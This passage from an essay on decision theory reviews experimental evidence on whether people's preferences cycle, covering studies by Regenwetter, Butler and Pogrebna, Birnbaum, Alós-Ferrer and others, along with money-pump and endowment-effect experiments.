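Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this standard can indicate a loop when the person is only switching between transitive rankings, as in Block and Marschak's procedure. For example, an adviser who teaches in three buildings and always picks the nearest meeting place might choose the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

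Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, the probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X can add up to at most 200%, because no ranking contains more than two of those three preferences. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 200%, which is within the limit. A second adviser with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30% would exceed it, with a total of 210%.

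Six of Tversky's eight students broke a limit of this kind, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Among 107 sets of pooled data from other studies, Regenwetter and colleagues found 12 that broke it, four of them significantly. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results. In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students each made 818 choices, covering three sets of gambles and some distractors. Two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student.

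These results undermine much of the older evidence for cycles, but they don't show that people's preferences are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

### Lotteries like the three portfolios

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier experimenters had rarely found cycles because they had little theory to guide their choice of lotteries. They designed 11 sets of three lotteries, most modelled on ones like the investor's portfolios. One set was as follows.

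| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes | Average prize | Matching portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11 | A |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10 | B |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 | C |

The chance that one lottery pays more than another is the same as for the matching portfolios, so someone who followed the investor's rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Unlike the portfolios, however, the three lotteries have different average prizes.

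The subjects were 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. Each chose between the lotteries in all 33 pairs, ranked the three lotteries in each set, and then answered the same 33 questions again. At the end, each student drew one question at random and played the chosen lottery for cash.

Excluding one control set, the students' answers to three related pairs formed a loop 26.5% of the time. This is only slightly more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce on average, since two of the eight possible combinations of three choices are loops.

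The repeated answers are better evidence on whether the loops were careless mistakes. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student gave the same three answers both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32%) were loops. The more consistent half of the students also had more loops, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others. If carelessness had caused most of the loops, we would expect the more consistent students to have fewer.

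Most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction the investor's rule implies. For the lotteries in the table, 59 of the 100 students made cyclical choices the first time, and all 59 preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Across the ten sets, cycles in this direction made up about 19 of the 26 percentage points. Butler and Pogrebna think this reflects how they set the average prizes, since the riskiest lottery had the highest average and the certain one usually had the lowest.

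### Separating errors from preferences

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) reanalysed the same data with a model that allows people to differ from one another and to make mistakes. In the model, each student has one true pattern of preferences for each set of lotteries, and answers each question against it with some probability. Asking every question twice lets researchers estimate that probability. If a person errs 10% of the time, the two answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

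A version of the model allowing only transitive patterns fitted significantly worse for eight of the 11 sets. The evidence for the reverse loop was strongest in three sets, where Birnbaum estimates that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students truly had that pattern. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%.

The investor's rule predicted choices poorly. Its loop appeared to a significant extent in only two sets, and in one of those the rule predicts transitive choices. Students who followed the rule should also have shown its loop in the three sets where the reverse loop was strongest, but nobody gave that pattern twice in any of them. Birnbaum finds the reverse loops more consistent with regret theory, which gives large gaps between payoffs more than proportional weight, whereas the investor's rule ignores the size of the gap.

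The 51% estimate needs some caution because it comes from the set in the table, which the model fits poorly. Thirty-three students made the reverse loop the first time but not the second, while only 13 changed in the other direction. The model assumes that true preferences stayed the same, but the ranking task in between may have changed them. The model fits the other two sets well.

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports a new experiment with lotteries of this design, in which 22 people made each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most people's data were consistent with transitive preferences, but seven people showed significant evidence of intransitive patterns at least some of the time. Fourteen changed their true preferences during the study. Regenwetter and colleagues were right that preferences vary, but this variation does not seem to explain every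 cycle.

Birnbaum also disputes their test. The second adviser's 90%, 90% and 30% could come from a single transitive ranking, X over Y over Z, if she makes mistakes 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% on the third. The test can also miss cycles. Suppose a person follows the loop a third of the time, the reverse loop a third of the time, and the ranking X over Y over Z otherwise. The three probabilities are then 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which pass easily, although the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

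### Evidence from response times

People tend to answer faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use this to separate cycles from noise. They conclude that someone prefers X to Y only if the person chose X at least as often as Y within every time limit, and more often within some. A bare majority for X is not enough if the choices of Y came quickly.

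They give an example from a brain-scanning experiment in which 30 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. One person made the following choices, where each lottery pays the stated amount or nothing.

| Chosen more often | Over | How often |
|---|---|---|
| $400 with probability 41% | $425 with probability 38% | 65% |
| $425 with probability 38% | $450 with probability 35% | 90% |
| $450 with probability 35% | $400 with probability 41% | 60% |

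All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a genuine cycle. Another person's majority choices also formed a loop, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so they draw no conclusion about it.

In the scanner data, the test settled every preference in 54% of the possible loops, and on average 14% of the settled loops were genuine cycles. That share ranged from zero to 50% from person to person. In a second dataset, in which 60 people each made 960 choices, the test settled every preference in 21% of the possible loops, and 19% of those were genuine cycles.

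The most common cycles resemble Mr. S.'s preferences over jobs. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much bigger prize, which took them back to where they started.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. Their proof assumes that stronger preferences produce faster answers and that the relation between strength and speed is the same throughout. Without this assumption, the adviser with three daily rankings could pass the test. If she took equally long over every question, she would choose the alumni centre over the library twice as often as the reverse within any time limit, and the same would hold for the other two pairs. A lot of evidence supports the assumption, but the conclusion about the cycles depends on it.

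How the experimenter presents the options also affects how often choices cycle. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found some cycles using the method of analysis Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. It also reports that people chose transitively much more often when the display helped them weigh up each option as a whole. This suggests that some cycles come from comparing options one feature at a time, as the scholarship committee did, and that a better display might remove these cycles without any special choice rule.

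### Choosing from all three

In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, students also ranked all three lotteries in a set together. With the lotteries in the first table, students chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 pairwise choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases the same student put Y above Z when ranking all three. Y came first in 48.5% of the rankings, X in 34% and Z in 17.5%.

The students' choices therefore depended on the menu, as the investor's do under the stopping rule. Under that rule they would have picked X, which has a 4/9 chance of paying the most of the three, but only about a third did. The certain £10 was more popular, although it has the lowest average payoff and is the least likely to pay the most.

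The experiment doesn't show whether students would have kept to these rankings. Butler and Pogrebna had every student rank the three lotteries, so no ranking could contain a cycle, and they didn't offer swaps afterwards. If they paid a student based on the ranking, they drew two of the three lotteries and played the one the student had ranked higher. No ranking could have given a student with cyclic preferences the preferred lottery from every pair.

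### Trading with people who reverse their preferences

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran actual money pumps in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990). They used preference reversal, a common inconsistency in which a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, but puts a higher price on the long shot.

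Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the long shot but prices the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4. A trader can sell them the long shot for $7, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4. They again hold neither bet but have lost $3. Chu and Chu found that it took at most three such rounds to stop people from reversing their preferences.

Their subjects behaved somewhat like the investor who discovers a loop by trading and then refuses to go on. But we can't tell from the result whether they corrected a price, revised a preference, or kept both and adopted a rule against being pumped. The loop also depended on stated prices, which people can get wrong without having cyclic preferences over the bets themselves. Butler and Pogrebna's control set used lotteries of the kind that usually produce preference reversals, and only 6% of the answers to its three pairwise choices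 formed a loop. People may find it much easier to correct a price after losing $3 than to give up a preference between two lotteries.

### Keeping what one was given

Jack Knetsch's *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989) is often the first evidence people cite for attachment to an endowment. Knetsch gave each student in one group a coffee mug and later offered to exchange it for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. A second group started with the chocolate and could exchange it for a mug. A third group chose between the two.

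| Starting point | Students | Ended with a mug | Ended with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

The students evidently gave great weight to what they already had, but keeping a mug is no evidence that they were guarding against a cycle. With only two goods and one offer, no cycle was apparent, and the selective rule would have let every student swap for the other good if they preferred it. If the mug owners had the same tastes as the third group and followed that rule, about 44% of them would have taken the chocolate.

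The rule of refusing every trade comes closer to what the students did. So does Mandler's account, in which many of them could not rank a mug against a chocolate bar and so kept what they had. Dislike of losses or a feeling that swapping wasn't worth the bother would produce the same figures. To test whether people keep an endowment because their preferences cycle, an experimenter would have to find people with cyclic preferences, give them one of the options, and compare how willing they are to swap when more offers are coming and when there is only one.

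### Varying answers on purpose

Experimenters who study cycles generally treat a changed answer as an error or a change of mind. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested whether people vary their answers deliberately. They asked subjects to choose between the same two lotteries three times in a row, and told them beforehand that the question would repeat. Subjects were therefore unlikely to have forgotten their earlier answers, and their tastes had little time to change. Even so, 71% varied their answers to at least one such question. When offered a coin toss between the lotteries for a small fee, 29% paid for it at least once.

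Paying for the coin is good evidence that some people prefer a mixture to either of its parts, which expected utility theory rules out. It is much weaker evidence that people randomise to cope with a cycle, because two options can't form a cycle and people with transitive preferences may also like mixtures, as did the traveller who tossed a coin between two trips. Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects also had no chance to trade away the lottery the coin selected, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept it.
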